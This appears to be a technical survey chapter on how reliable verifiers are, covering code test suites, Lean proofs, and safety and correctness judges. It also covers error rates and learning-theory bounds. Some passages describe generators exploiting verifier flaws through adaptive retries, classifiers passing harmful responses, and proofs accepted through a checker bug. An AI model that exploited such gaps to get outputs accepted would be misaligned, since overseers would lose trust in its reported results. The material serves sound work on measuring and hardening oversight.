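A test suite compares a program's results with the expected ones on chosen inputs, so passing it doesn't show that the program is correct on others. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured how much the small suites in HumanEval miss. They had ChatGPT write difficult inputs, generated many variations automatically, and took the expected outputs from a reference solution. This raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.1. Measured success rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had.

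In one problem, the program had to return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted the common elements and then converted the result to a set, which in Python doesn't preserve order. The original tests used short lists for which the output happened to come out sorted, so the program passed.

Adding tests can make a verifier reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MBPP in which 15.3% of a model's programs passed the original tests but failed an extended set. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong. They also cite a study in which language models wrote tests to repair weak suites. Of those tests, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference solution.

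SWE-bench's tests for real software sometimes reject correct code and accept faulty code. Each task is to write a patch, a change to the code that resolves a GitHub issue, and the tests come from the change that originally resolved it. Developers wrote most of these tests to confirm that fix, so the tests can reject a correct patch that works differently or miss faults that the original fix didn't have.

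OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One suite imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior the task had not requested. In one case, the original change had resolved three issues, but the task described only one.

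These shares don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models assess all 500 tasks and flagged 23% as having tests that reject some reasonable fixes. They also flagged 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, where tasks are larger. On tasks with known labels, their method caught 89% of the faulty test suites and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

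Aggarwal and Hu then had a language model loosen the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% now passed. Some of those passes are probably wrong, since looser tests also let bad patches through. When they forced the same loosening on tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed.

The tests also accept wrong patches. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a patch that changes the output of Django's `escape` function but doesn't change `urlize`, a function that depends on `escape`. The developers' tests check only the output of `escape`, so the incomplete patch passes.

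*SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones, or about 20%. Before that, the researchers had revised or removed new tests that were tied to the reference fix, which they found in 53 of the 500 tasks. *SWE-ABS* describes passing the original developer tests as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. However, correct patches failed those tests in OpenAI's examples, so passing them is not necessary.

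In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) report a higher rate of false accepts. Patches by Claude Opus 4.8 passed the tests on 85.0% of the tasks. A language-model auditor then searched for inputs on which each patch behaved differently from the human fix. The audit lowered the share to 58.2%, rejecting nearly a third of the patches that had passed. This may overstate the violation rate, because a patch can differ from the human fix in behavior that the issue doesn't specify.

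### Formal proof

Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs someone chose, a proof can cover every input. The developer writes the specification as a mathematical statement, and a proof checker such as Lean checks whether a proof of it is valid. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that writing proofs is therefore one of the best uses of language models. If a model writes a faulty step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

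This makes f essentially zero for the formal statement, but that statement may still be a poor translation of what people meant. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such errors in five collections of mathematics problems written in Lean. Their programs searched 13 versions of the collections, about 10,000 problems, for known hazards. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, and 2/0 as 0. If a statement contained a subtraction or a division, the programs tried to prove that the result could not be negative or the divisor could not be zero, and reported a finding if they could not.

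The audit produced 4,833 findings, but this is not the number of faulty problems, because the versions overlap, one problem can trigger several findings, and some findings are false alarms. The programs mechanically certified a defect for 398 of the findings. Half of those were statements in one collection, ProverBench, in which something that should have been left to prove was written as an axiom.

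A faulty formal statement can make the checker accept a proof that doesn't solve the intended problem or reject one that does. In one problem from the CombiBench collection, the formal assumptions contradicted each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a trivial proof passed. Other statements were false as written, so the checker had to reject every attempt, including those that solved the intended problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 such statements. Of two provers that had solved none of the originals, one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two.

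The code around the checker can still have bugs. In Lean versions before 4.20, a bug let one command report success even though Lean's core had not checked the proof. At least three published solutions by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

Specifications can contain errors even after careful human work. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that people translated into Lean and reviewed. An audit by language models then revealed translation mistakes in 11 of the statements. In seven others, the published theorem was false as stated because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one.

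The gap is much smaller when a requirement is short and already mathematical. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof for which Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem itself fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A reader who trusts the checker needs to examine only that line and the definitions it uses.

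### Proofs about software

Most software requirements are harder to state. Ma and colleagues give the example of a chart that cuts off part of its data. Their specification requires every point to lie inside the chart's boundaries and each boundary to touch a point. With only the first condition, a program that drew an enormous, almost empty chart would pass.

Researchers built formal specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using the known fixes as a guide. When they gave Claude Opus 4.8 these specifications, the share of tasks whose tests it passed rose from 85.0% to an average of 95.1%. When the model had to write its own specification first, it did no better than without one.

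In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications the model wrote passed an audit. The most common failure, in 42.5% of cases, was leaving out part of the behavior the issue required. The specifications were usually correct for the functions they covered, but because of these omissions, a program could satisfy one completely and still not fix the issue. These rates are estimates because the auditors were also language models.

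Even a correct specification covers only what it mentions. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs apply to 239 entry points, small programs that call a library with test data. The proofs show that these programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. They assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

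This is a strong result, since testing could never cover all those inputs. But an image-reading library could satisfy the property and still show the wrong picture. The proofs also don't cover other ways of calling the library, or faults in a real processor that the model leaves out.

### Should AI safety rest on specifications and proofs?

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose applying this approach to AI systems as a whole. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then either proves that the system meets the specification within the world model or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

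The main argument for proofs is that tests cover only the situations someone tried. A system could pass every test and still behave badly in a situation its testers didn't foresee, and this becomes more worrying as systems become more capable than their testers. A proof covers every situation in the world model. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so people could use proofs written by an AI they don't trust.

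The main objection is that the properties people care about most are hard to state formally. "The system harms nobody" has no agreed definition, and its truth depends on how people react to what the system does. Even the phone number rule depended on what a string of digits referred to. If the specification leaves out a kind of harm, or the world model leaves out a way of causing harm, even a valid proof gives false confidence.

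Supporters can reply that a safety specification doesn't have to capture everything people value. It can cover one hazard in one setting, such as a machine exceeding a certain temperature. It can also be overly cautious, because rejecting some safe actions makes a system less useful but not less safe. This argument works for quantities that instruments can measure. It is weaker for conversation, where a rule strict enough to exclude every harmful response might exclude most useful ones.

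AI could also help write and check the specifications. Language models found the 11 mistakes that human reviewers of the Annals theorems had missed, but Claude Opus 4.8 omitted required behavior from over 40% of the software specifications it wrote. Models currently look more useful for finding faults in a specification than for writing one on their own.

A third reply is that the alternatives have the same problem, but it is harder to see. A classifier trained on examples of harm also contains a definition of harm, but one that nobody can read. With a written specification, critics can at least find what is missing. That is a good reason to write down whatever can be stated exactly, though it doesn't make the remaining properties easier to state.

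### Testing a specification

As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, no proof can establish that a specification matches an informal intention. Developers can still look for evidence of a mismatch.

One way to test a verifier is to plant violations and check that it rejects them. In mutation testing, a version of this method, programmers make a small change to a correct program, such as replacing "<" with "≤", and check whether the tests fail. Ma and colleagues require each of their specifications to reject the original faulty code and most of the slightly changed versions of the fixed code. Language-model auditors then try to write a wrong program that the specification accepts. *SWE-ABS* has a model write plausible wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then adds tests to reject them.

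The planted violations have to be based on the requirement itself, "the reply gives no phone number." Someone who has seen only that sentence is more likely to try spelled-out digits than a developer working from the phone number specification, who will probably try only hyphens, dots and spaces.

Paraphrases of valid outputs test whether a verifier wrongly rejects them. Xin's rewrites do this for mathematical answers. For code, *SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates a test suite on both correct and incorrect patches for the same issue. A suite that accepts only the reference patch would reject all the incorrect patches, but also the other correct ones.

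Planted violations and paraphrases can reveal a verifier's errors but don't measure how often those errors will occur, because developers choose the test cases and a model's real outputs have a different mix. To estimate error rates, someone has to judge real outputs. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) did this for checking programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. A mathematically trained author examined 177 outputs and confirmed the programs' verdicts on 99 of the 101 they had accepted and 74 of the 76 they had rejected. The paper reports a false-accept rate of 2.0%, but this is the share of accepted outputs not confirmed as valid (2 of 101), which corresponds to v rather than f.

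A developer can also ask a second person to write a specification from the same requirement without seeing the first one. If the two specifications disagree on an output, at least one is wrong, and a program can search for such outputs without being given the right answer. For phone numbers, the second author might well forbid numbers with the area code in parentheses, which the first specification doesn't cover. The two would then disagree on (202) 555-0143. If both specifications are formal, a proof that they are equivalent can replace the search. Neither method finds a mistake that both authors made, such as forgetting that people can write numbers as words.

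## How accurate are trained classifiers and language-model judges?

A rule about digits can't determine whether 4155550126 is a phone number or an order number, but someone who reads the whole reply can usually tell. A learned verifier is a model that developers have trained on labeled examples, or given written instructions, to make this kind of judgment. It can check requirements that nobody knows how to write as a program, such as "the reply does not help anyone cause harm" or "the source document supports every claim in the summary". But nobody can read the rule it applies, so developers have to measure its error rates.

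### Building a learned verifier

Developers first write a policy for annotators that defines which texts count as violations. A policy on phone numbers, for example, must specify whether a company's public hotline counts and how to label a number missing its last digit.

Developers then need examples. Real outputs match what the verifier will see in use, but violations among them may be rare. If one reply in 1,000 contains a phone number, 10,000 replies yield about ten violations, so developers often have a language model write more. The most informative examples are near-misses, also called hard negatives, which differ from an example with the opposite label only in the detail that matters. "Call Ana on 4155550126" and "Ana's order is 4155550126" make such a pair. For factual support, if a document reports that a drug reduced pain in two of three trials, a near-miss is the claim that it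 did so in all three. Without such pairs, a classifier could score well by flagging every long string of digits, which is the rule the developer was trying to replace.

People can label the examples, or developers can derive the labels automatically. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes a common method for labeling single steps of a mathematical solution. A language model continues from the step several times, and the step counts as correct if a continuation reaches the right answer. This requires no human labeling, but the label will be wrong if the model recovers from a bad step or fails after a good one.

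To train a classifier, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number p, the estimated probability of a violation. They then train the model to lower the cross-entropy, which is the average over all examples of −log p for those labeled as violations and −log(1−p) for those labeled as acceptable. Confident mistakes increase the cross-entropy most, since −log p is 0.69 for a violation given p = 0.5 and 4.6 for one given p = 0.01.

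The last step is to choose a threshold for p using examples held out from training. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Jev-as-a-Reward* for Jev, a commercial model that returns only the probability of a fixed label. They asked it whether a response meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property or society. A verdict counted as confident if Jev gave it a probability of at least τ, and a stronger judge could handle the rest. They set τ to 0.93, the smallest value for which at least 95% of confident verdicts were right on 100 human-labeled items. On Jev's next version, the same rule would have lowered τ to 0.86 because of one or two items, so they kept 0.93. A sample of 100 is evidently too small to set a threshold precisely.

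### Classifiers, prompted judges and judges that reason

A trained classifier processes the text once and returns a score, so it is fast enough to check every output. But the score reflects only the policy behind the training labels, so developers have to relabel the data and retrain the classifier if the policy changes.

A prompted judge is a general language model that receives the policy in its prompt. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), the judge receives a complete safety policy, the user's request and the response, and is asked to output either a label of "safe" or "unsafe" or a rating from 1 to 5. Users can change the policy by editing the prompt, but Venktesh and colleagues report that prompted judges often do worse than fine-tuned ones on reasoning benchmarks.

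Whole-number ratings also discard information. Kwok and colleagues found that 27% of comparisons ended in a tie when a judge gave whole-number ratings to attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks. In one task, two attempts made a slow database query faster, but only one had checked its results against the original query on the real database. This difference appeared in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning, but in mild phrases such as "slightly cleaner", and rounding the rating can easily hide such a mild preference.

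The third type is a model trained to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Developers can fine-tune it on critiques from a stronger model, keeping only those that reach the right verdict, or use reinforcement learning. The probability it gives to the word "correct" in its verdict can serve as the score. It can carry out a calculation that a classifier would have to approximate in one pass, but it has to generate a long text for every check.

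### Error rates for harmful content

Lee and colleagues tested Jev on WildGuardTest, a set of human-labeled responses. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. For comparison, they tested two openly released safety classifiers, with thresholds that left the same share of responses undecided. Llama Guard 3 confidently passed 10.9% of the harmful responses, and WildGuard passed 12.4%.

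If a guaranteed generation system delivered only the responses that Jev confidently passed, the false-accept rate f would be 11.2%, so the verifier could cut the odds of a violation by at most a factor of nine. About 0.1% of delivered responses would be harmful if 1% of the generator's responses were, and about 1.2% if 10% were.

A threshold chosen for 95% accuracy could leave such a high f because accuracy combines both types of error and most responses are harmless. If 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, a judge that misses 11 of the harmful ones and makes no other mistake is 98.9% accurate. Raising τ to 0.99 cut Jev's confident misses to 1.9% of harmful responses but left 63% of all responses undecided, and a system without a second judge would have to reject those. A second judge may not help much, since GPT-4o-mini was right only 27–37% of the time on responses where Jev was unsure whether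 the model had refused the request.

Jev was better calibrated than Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, but all three missed about the same share of harmful responses. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. Jev's confidence differed from its accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for Llama Guard 3 and 5.6 for WildGuard. The three models also missed many of the same responses. Llama Guard 3 passed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev missed, but would have passed only about three if their errors were independent.

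Some studies check one judge against others. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), three strong judges agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on an average of 98.1% of verdicts in a sample of 500 prompts. This is good evidence that a different judge would have produced similar results, but comparing verdicts can't detect harmful responses that all four judges passed.

Deliberate attacks on a learned verifier raise its error rates.

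### Error rates for correctness

Correctness is easier to study, because mathematics problems have known answers and tests can check most programs. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied both a rule-based checker and a language-model verifier. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) measured three reward models. The table gives their error rates, and the first two rows come from Gupta and Joshi. The last two columns apply the formula for v to each pair of rates.

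| Verifier and task | Correct answers rejected (1−t) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | Accepted answers that are wrong (v), if q = 50% | The same, if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 10.4% | none found | 0% | 0% |
| Language-model verifier, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 29% | 78% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, GSM8K | 39.2% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 23% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, GSM8K | 32.4% | 21.6% | 24% | 74% |
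| RM-Mistral-7B, programming problems | 23.3% | 53% | 41% | 86% |

The language-model verifier and AceMath have similar values of t − f (0.50 and 0.59) but very different violation rates. AceMath's errors do less harm in guaranteed generation. At q = 50%, its v is about a ninth as large, although it needs about 3.2 draws per accepted answer instead of 1.7.

The rates in different rows can't be used to rank the verifiers, because the wrong answers came from different sources. El Mansouri and colleagues made theirs by changing numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to correct programs. AceMath's 2.0% therefore means that it accepted about 15 of 747 altered solutions. Changing a number often makes a solution contradict itself, while a model's own mistakes may be consistent throughout, so AceMath's f could be much higher on a real generator's errors. Its high rejection rate also depends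 on the threshold that turned its scores into verdicts. With a lower threshold, it would have accepted more answers, both correct and wrong.

The rule-based checker had the advantage of a reference answer, but it made mistakes like those described in the previous section. For example, Cai and colleagues describe a checker that rejects 12/36 because the reference is 1/3.

### Error rates for instructions and rubrics

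For open-ended tasks, developers often give a judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria to check one at a time. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that compared a weak judge with a panel of leading models. On medical rubrics, the weak judge accepted 10.3% of the criteria that the panel rejected, and rejected 6.8% of those that the panel accepted. On science rubrics, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%. Because the panel also consists of models, these figures leave out any errors it shares with the judge.

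They also cite a benchmark for judges of instruction following. The balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, where guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of t and 1−f, so it does not determine either rate. A judge at 85% might accept no violations and reject 30% of valid outputs, or accept every valid output and 30% of the violations. The first would be a sound verifier, while the second could reduce the odds of a violation only about threefold.

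### The same verifier with a different generator

All these rates depend on both the verifier and the outputs it judged. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Variation in Verification* by using 15 models both as generators and as verifiers. Each verifier read a problem and a solution, reasoned about the solution, and gave a verdict without a reference answer.

On mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Its f, the share of wrong solutions it accepted, thus rose from 32% to 83%. Zhou and colleagues compared the generators on the same problems, using only those on which every generator had produced at least one wrong solution. They found the same pattern for nearly all the verifiers, and in knowledge and language reasoning as well as mathematics.

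They suggest this happens because weak models make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while a strong model that misses a case early on tends to reason consistently from there. A separate language model checked the solutions for surface-level errors and found fewer of them as the generators got stronger.

As with the HumanEval programs, a strong generator's accepted solutions can still be more reliable than a weak one's despite the higher f, because it produces fewer wrong solutions. But the verifier improves the strong generator's results less. On 181 fairly easy problems in Zhou and colleagues' tests, Gemma 2 9B trailed the 27B version by 10.3 points before GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions and by 2.5 points afterward.

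The true-accept rate t depended mainly on how hard the problem was. According to Gupta and Joshi, verifiers in this study rejected 0.6% of correct solutions to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so they rejected correct solutions when their own were wrong. This happened in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. A stronger verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy leveled off at about 65%.

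A developer who changes either the verifier or the generator therefore has to measure the error rates again. Testing a new verifier is cheap if labels already exist. Lee and colleagues ran a new version of Jev on all 4,324 of their test items for $0.14 and found 29 confident misses, compared with 30 for the earlier version. Testing a new generator costs more because people have to label its outputs.

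### When the labels are wrong

Labels limit how small an error rate anyone can measure. Take a verifier with t = 95% and f = 0.1%, and test it on 10,000 texts that annotators labeled as violations. Suppose 1% of these labels are wrong, so 100 of the texts are actually acceptable. The verifier accepts 95 of those 100, as it should, and about 10 of the 9,900 real violations. The test records 105 false accepts, or 1.05%, which is ten times the true rate. In general, if a share e of the texts labeled as violations are acceptable,

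measured f = (1−e)f + et,

as long as the verifier is as likely to accept the mislabeled texts as any other acceptable ones. Even a sound verifier would appear to have an f of 0.95% here. To measure f at all, the label error rate has to be well below f itself.

Experts can correct this mistake with little effort by rechecking the 105 disputed texts. But label errors can also make a verifier look better than it is. Suppose annotators miss 100 subtle violations out of 10,000, and a verifier trained on similar labels accepts those same 100 plus 10 others. Its true f is 1.1%, but its measured f is only 0.1%, because the test counts 10 accepted texts among 9,900 labeled violations. Rechecking disputed texts would not reveal the 100 missed violations, because the verifier and the labels agree on them. Finding them also requires rechecking a sample of the accepted texts.

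A label error rate of 1% would be good by current standards. Gupta and Joshi cite findings that about 20% of labels were wrong in PRM800K, a dataset of judgments on individual steps of mathematical solutions, and that 62% of sampled database-query problems contained annotation errors.

Some labels are doubtful because the policy is vague, not because the labelers were careless. The safety classifier Qwen3Guard has a third label, "Controversial", between safe and unsafe. Lee and colleagues counted "Controversial" as safe when they used the classifier to measure harm, so that they included only clear harm. Counting it as unsafe would have changed the measured rates even though the outputs and the classifier were the same. A vague policy therefore makes f ambiguous, and a developer has to decide how to count borderline cases before reporting a single number.

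### When experts disagree

Experienced people who follow the same rubric often disagree about some properties. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a test of whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

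Two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time before discussion, barely more than chance, and 49% of the time afterward. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that researchers had discussed and reported strong confidence in, and there were just 65 such comparisons. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that researchers agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time.

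The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the pairs, and most of the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

A perfect verifier would score about 87% on this test if each pair has a right answer and researchers find it independently with equal probability. Under those assumptions, 77% agreement implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time, so about 13% of the labels would be wrong. If there is no right answer, the requirement r is undefined until the designer says whose judgment counts. The 92 pairs are also the clearer cases, because the rest were filtered out. A verifier in use would have to judge the less clear pairs too, including those on which two experts agree only about half the time.

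### Which practices have evidence behind them?

Giving the judge the human annotators' rubric seems worthwhile. In tests by Baig and colleagues, this raised Fable 5's agreement from 46% to 60%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's only from 46% to 48%. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so most of the smaller gains could be due to chance. Adding examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models and hurt others. Models given these examples often relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked.

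Modest evidence supports using narrow criteria. Kwok and colleagues used three narrower questions that did slightly better together than any one did alone, but part of this gain may come from averaging three scores.

Suppose a reply must meet all ten criteria on a checklist, and the judge has the error rates from the medical rubrics, independently for each criterion. A reply that meets all ten passes with probability 0.932^10, or 49%, so the checklist rejects about half of the valid replies. A reply that fails exactly one passes with probability 0.103 × 0.932^9, or 5.5%. The ratio of these probabilities is about nine, the same as for a single criterion, so the checklist is no better at distinguishing valid replies from those with one fault. It does much better against replies with several faults. For nearly acceptable replies, a checklist helps only if the judge can answer narrower questions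 more accurately. Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard benchmark but worked better for training, so the evidence for checklists is partly about training rather than verification.

Giving a verifier the correct answer helps because it no longer has to solve the problem itself. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers' own failed solutions accounted for a large share of the wrongful rejections they examined. References also seem to help in writing rubrics. Gupta and Joshi report that models trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 32.0 when the rubrics were written without references. But a reference alone doesn't make a judge reliable. In another study Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with references were less accurate on hard items, by about 20 points for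 general-purpose models and 8 points for the best systems available.

The case for training on hard negatives is mostly indirect. Venktesh and colleagues describe a verifier whose training data included altered versions of correct reasoning, which helped it generalize beyond mathematics, but they do not report a comparison that isolates the effect. The results with different generators are a better reason to use hard negatives, because a verifier trained only on a weak model's self-contradictions has had few examples of a strong model's internally consistent mistakes. Developers can collect those mistakes by running the intended generator, having people label a sample of the outputs that the verifier accepts, and adding the violations they find to the training set. They still need a separate random sample to measure error rates, because the collected violations are all outputs that the verifier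 wrongly accepted.

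## How much data does it take to learn a verifier that never accepts a violation?

A developer who plans to train a verifier needs to know how many examples it will take and whether training can bring the false-accept rate f to zero. Learning theory can be used to answer both questions under explicit assumptions. In its standard framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a learner receives random examples labeled with the right answers and must find a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same source. The learner is allowed to fail with probability up to δ, because an unlucky sample can mislead any learner.

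A learner can't infer anything about unseen cases from examples unless the possible rules are restricted. The learner therefore chooses from a class H of candidate verifiers fixed in advance, where |H| is the number of candidates. H might contain 33 language-model judges, or one verifier for every setting of a classifier's weights. The usual assumption, called realizability, is that one verifier in H is perfect.

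*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) applies this framework to step-by-step solutions. Its verifiers check each step given the problem and the earlier steps, and accept a solution if they accept every step.

### Accuracy on a fixed distribution

The simplest goal is a verifier that is accurate on average. The learner receives solutions from a fixed distribution D, some correct and some faulty, and an expert marks the first wrong step in each faulty one. The learned verifier must be right about at least a share 1−ε of new solutions from D. The learner can choose any verifier in H that makes no mistakes on the training examples, provided it has

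m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

of them. The proof is short. A verifier with an error rate of at least ε judges one random example correctly with probability at most 1−ε, and m independent examples with probability at most (1−ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| such verifiers, so the probability that any of them makes no mistakes is at most |H|·e^(−εm). For the m above, this equals δ.

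With about a million candidates (|H| = 2^20), ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 100 × (13.86 + 3.00), or about 1,700 examples. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 69 examples. For infinite classes, a similar formula uses the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which H can produce every possible combination of verdicts.

The formula always gives enough examples, but far more than real classifiers need. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, which has up to 2^(16 billion) settings, the formula gives 1.1 trillion examples. Developers train useful classifiers with far fewer, so the theory is better for comparing kinds of guarantee than for predicting training set size.

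If few of the solutions in D are correct, the violation rate can also be far above the 1% error rate.

### Why retrying breaks the guarantee

The guarantee covers solutions drawn from D, each judged once. Balcan and colleagues point out that it does not hold when a generator uses the verifier's feedback. A language model told that step 7 is wrong will probably keep the first six steps and rewrite the seventh until the verifier accepts. Independent retries on one prompt leave the violation rate unchanged, but these rewrites depend on earlier verdicts and are no longer drawn from D.

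Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts any step that begins with "By symmetry". If faulty steps of this kind occur in one of every 10,000 solutions in D, a training set of 1,700 solutions will probably contain none, and the flaw adds only 0.01 percentage points to the error rate. Suppose also that the generator can't find the right step, and each rewrite has a 5% chance of beginning with those words. After 20 rewrites, there is a 64% chance that the verifier has accepted a faulty step.

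*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) describes the same problem. Its method controls false accepts using labeled records of complete past runs, so the data include the generator's adaptation. This works if each new run comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

### Verifiers that accept no faulty solution

Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal, the trustable verifier. Only the problems, not the solutions, now have to come from a fixed distribution. On at least a fraction 1−ε of these problems, the verifier must reject every faulty solution, including kinds that never appeared in training. On those problems f is zero, so with ε = 0.01, at most 1% of problems can end in an accepted faulty solution, however many attempts the generator makes.

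A verifier that rejected everything would never accept a violation, so a trustable verifier must also accept correct solutions. A solution is correct here if a trusted source, the reference reasoner, could have produced it. Even a valid argument counts as faulty if the reference reasoner would never produce it.

How much data this takes depends on how many of the reference solutions the learner sees. If each problem has only a few and the learner sees them all, any step that departs from every one of them is faulty and can serve as a negative example. A verifier can accept a faulty solution only if it accepts the step where that solution first departs from all the reference solutions, so a verifier that rejects every such step is sound on that problem. The earlier proof then applies with problems in place of solutions, and about 1,700 problems are again enough for the learned verifier to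 accept exactly the reference solutions on 99% of new problems.

This requires a finite set of possible steps. If a step consists of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^94 possible steps. A developer could check only a sample of the departures, so the proof would no longer apply.

### Learning from one correct solution per problem

Many problems have too many correct solutions to list. Suppose the learner instead sees one random correct solution for each problem. A solution missing from the data may be faulty or merely unseen, so the learner has no negative examples. Balcan and colleagues propose this algorithm:

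1. Discard every verifier in H that rejects a correct solution in the training data.

2. Accept a new solution only if all the remaining verifiers accept it.

By assumption, H contains a perfect verifier. The first step never discards this verifier, because it accepts every correct solution, and in the second step it blocks every faulty one. The combined verifier is therefore sound on every problem, however little training data it has. More data makes it more complete by removing verifiers that could block correct solutions.

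For the combined verifier to accept at least a share 1−η of the correct solutions on at least a share 1−ε of problems, it is enough to have

m = (1/(ηε))(|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

examples. The number of candidates now appears directly instead of through its logarithm. This is because the combined verifier usually isn't a member of H. It depends on which verifiers remain, and H has 2^|H| subsets. The proof has to rule out every bad subset instead of every bad verifier, and the logarithm of 2^|H| is |H| ln 2.

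Some classes need a number of examples proportional to |H|. Suppose a problem has |H| possible solutions, exactly one of them is faulty, and each verifier in H rejects a different one. Each correct solution given as an example eliminates only the verifier that rejects it, so the combined verifier accepts only solutions that have appeared as examples. With |H| = 2^20, it needs about 730,000 random examples to accept half of the correct solutions and 2.4 million to accept 90%.

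No algorithm can avoid this. Balcan and colleagues prove that with |H|/4 examples or fewer, here 262,144, any verifier that accepts at least half of the correct solutions has at least a one-in-three chance of also accepting the faulty solution. High average accuracy would take no data, since a verifier that accepts everything is wrong about only one solution in a million. But a generator that keeps trying new solutions could eventually find the faulty one.

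### When structure removes the gap

Suppose that every step in a solution applies one of 20 axioms, and the learner doesn't know which axioms are valid. H contains one verifier for each possible set of valid axioms, so it again has 2^20 members. The combined verifier allows exactly the axioms that appear in the correct solutions it has seen. This verifier is also in H, so the short proof applies directly, and |H| ln 2 shrinks to ln|H|. A class is called intersection-closed if combining its members in this way always gives another member.

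The table compares the four cases for |H| = 2^20, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

| What the learner sees | What the verifier must do | Number of examples that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled correct and faulty solutions | judge 99% of solutions from the same source correctly | 1,700 |
| All correct solutions to each problem | accept exactly those solutions on 99% of problems | 1,700 problems |
| One correct solution per problem, any H | accept no faulty solution, and at least half of the correct ones on 99% of problems | 145 million |
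| One correct solution per problem, intersection-closed H | accept no faulty solution, and at least half of the correct ones on 99% of problems | 3,400 |

A sound learner that sees only correct examples can accept only what it can build from parts of those examples. The two classes have the same number of verifiers, but the learner has to learn about 20 axioms in one and a million separate solutions in the other.

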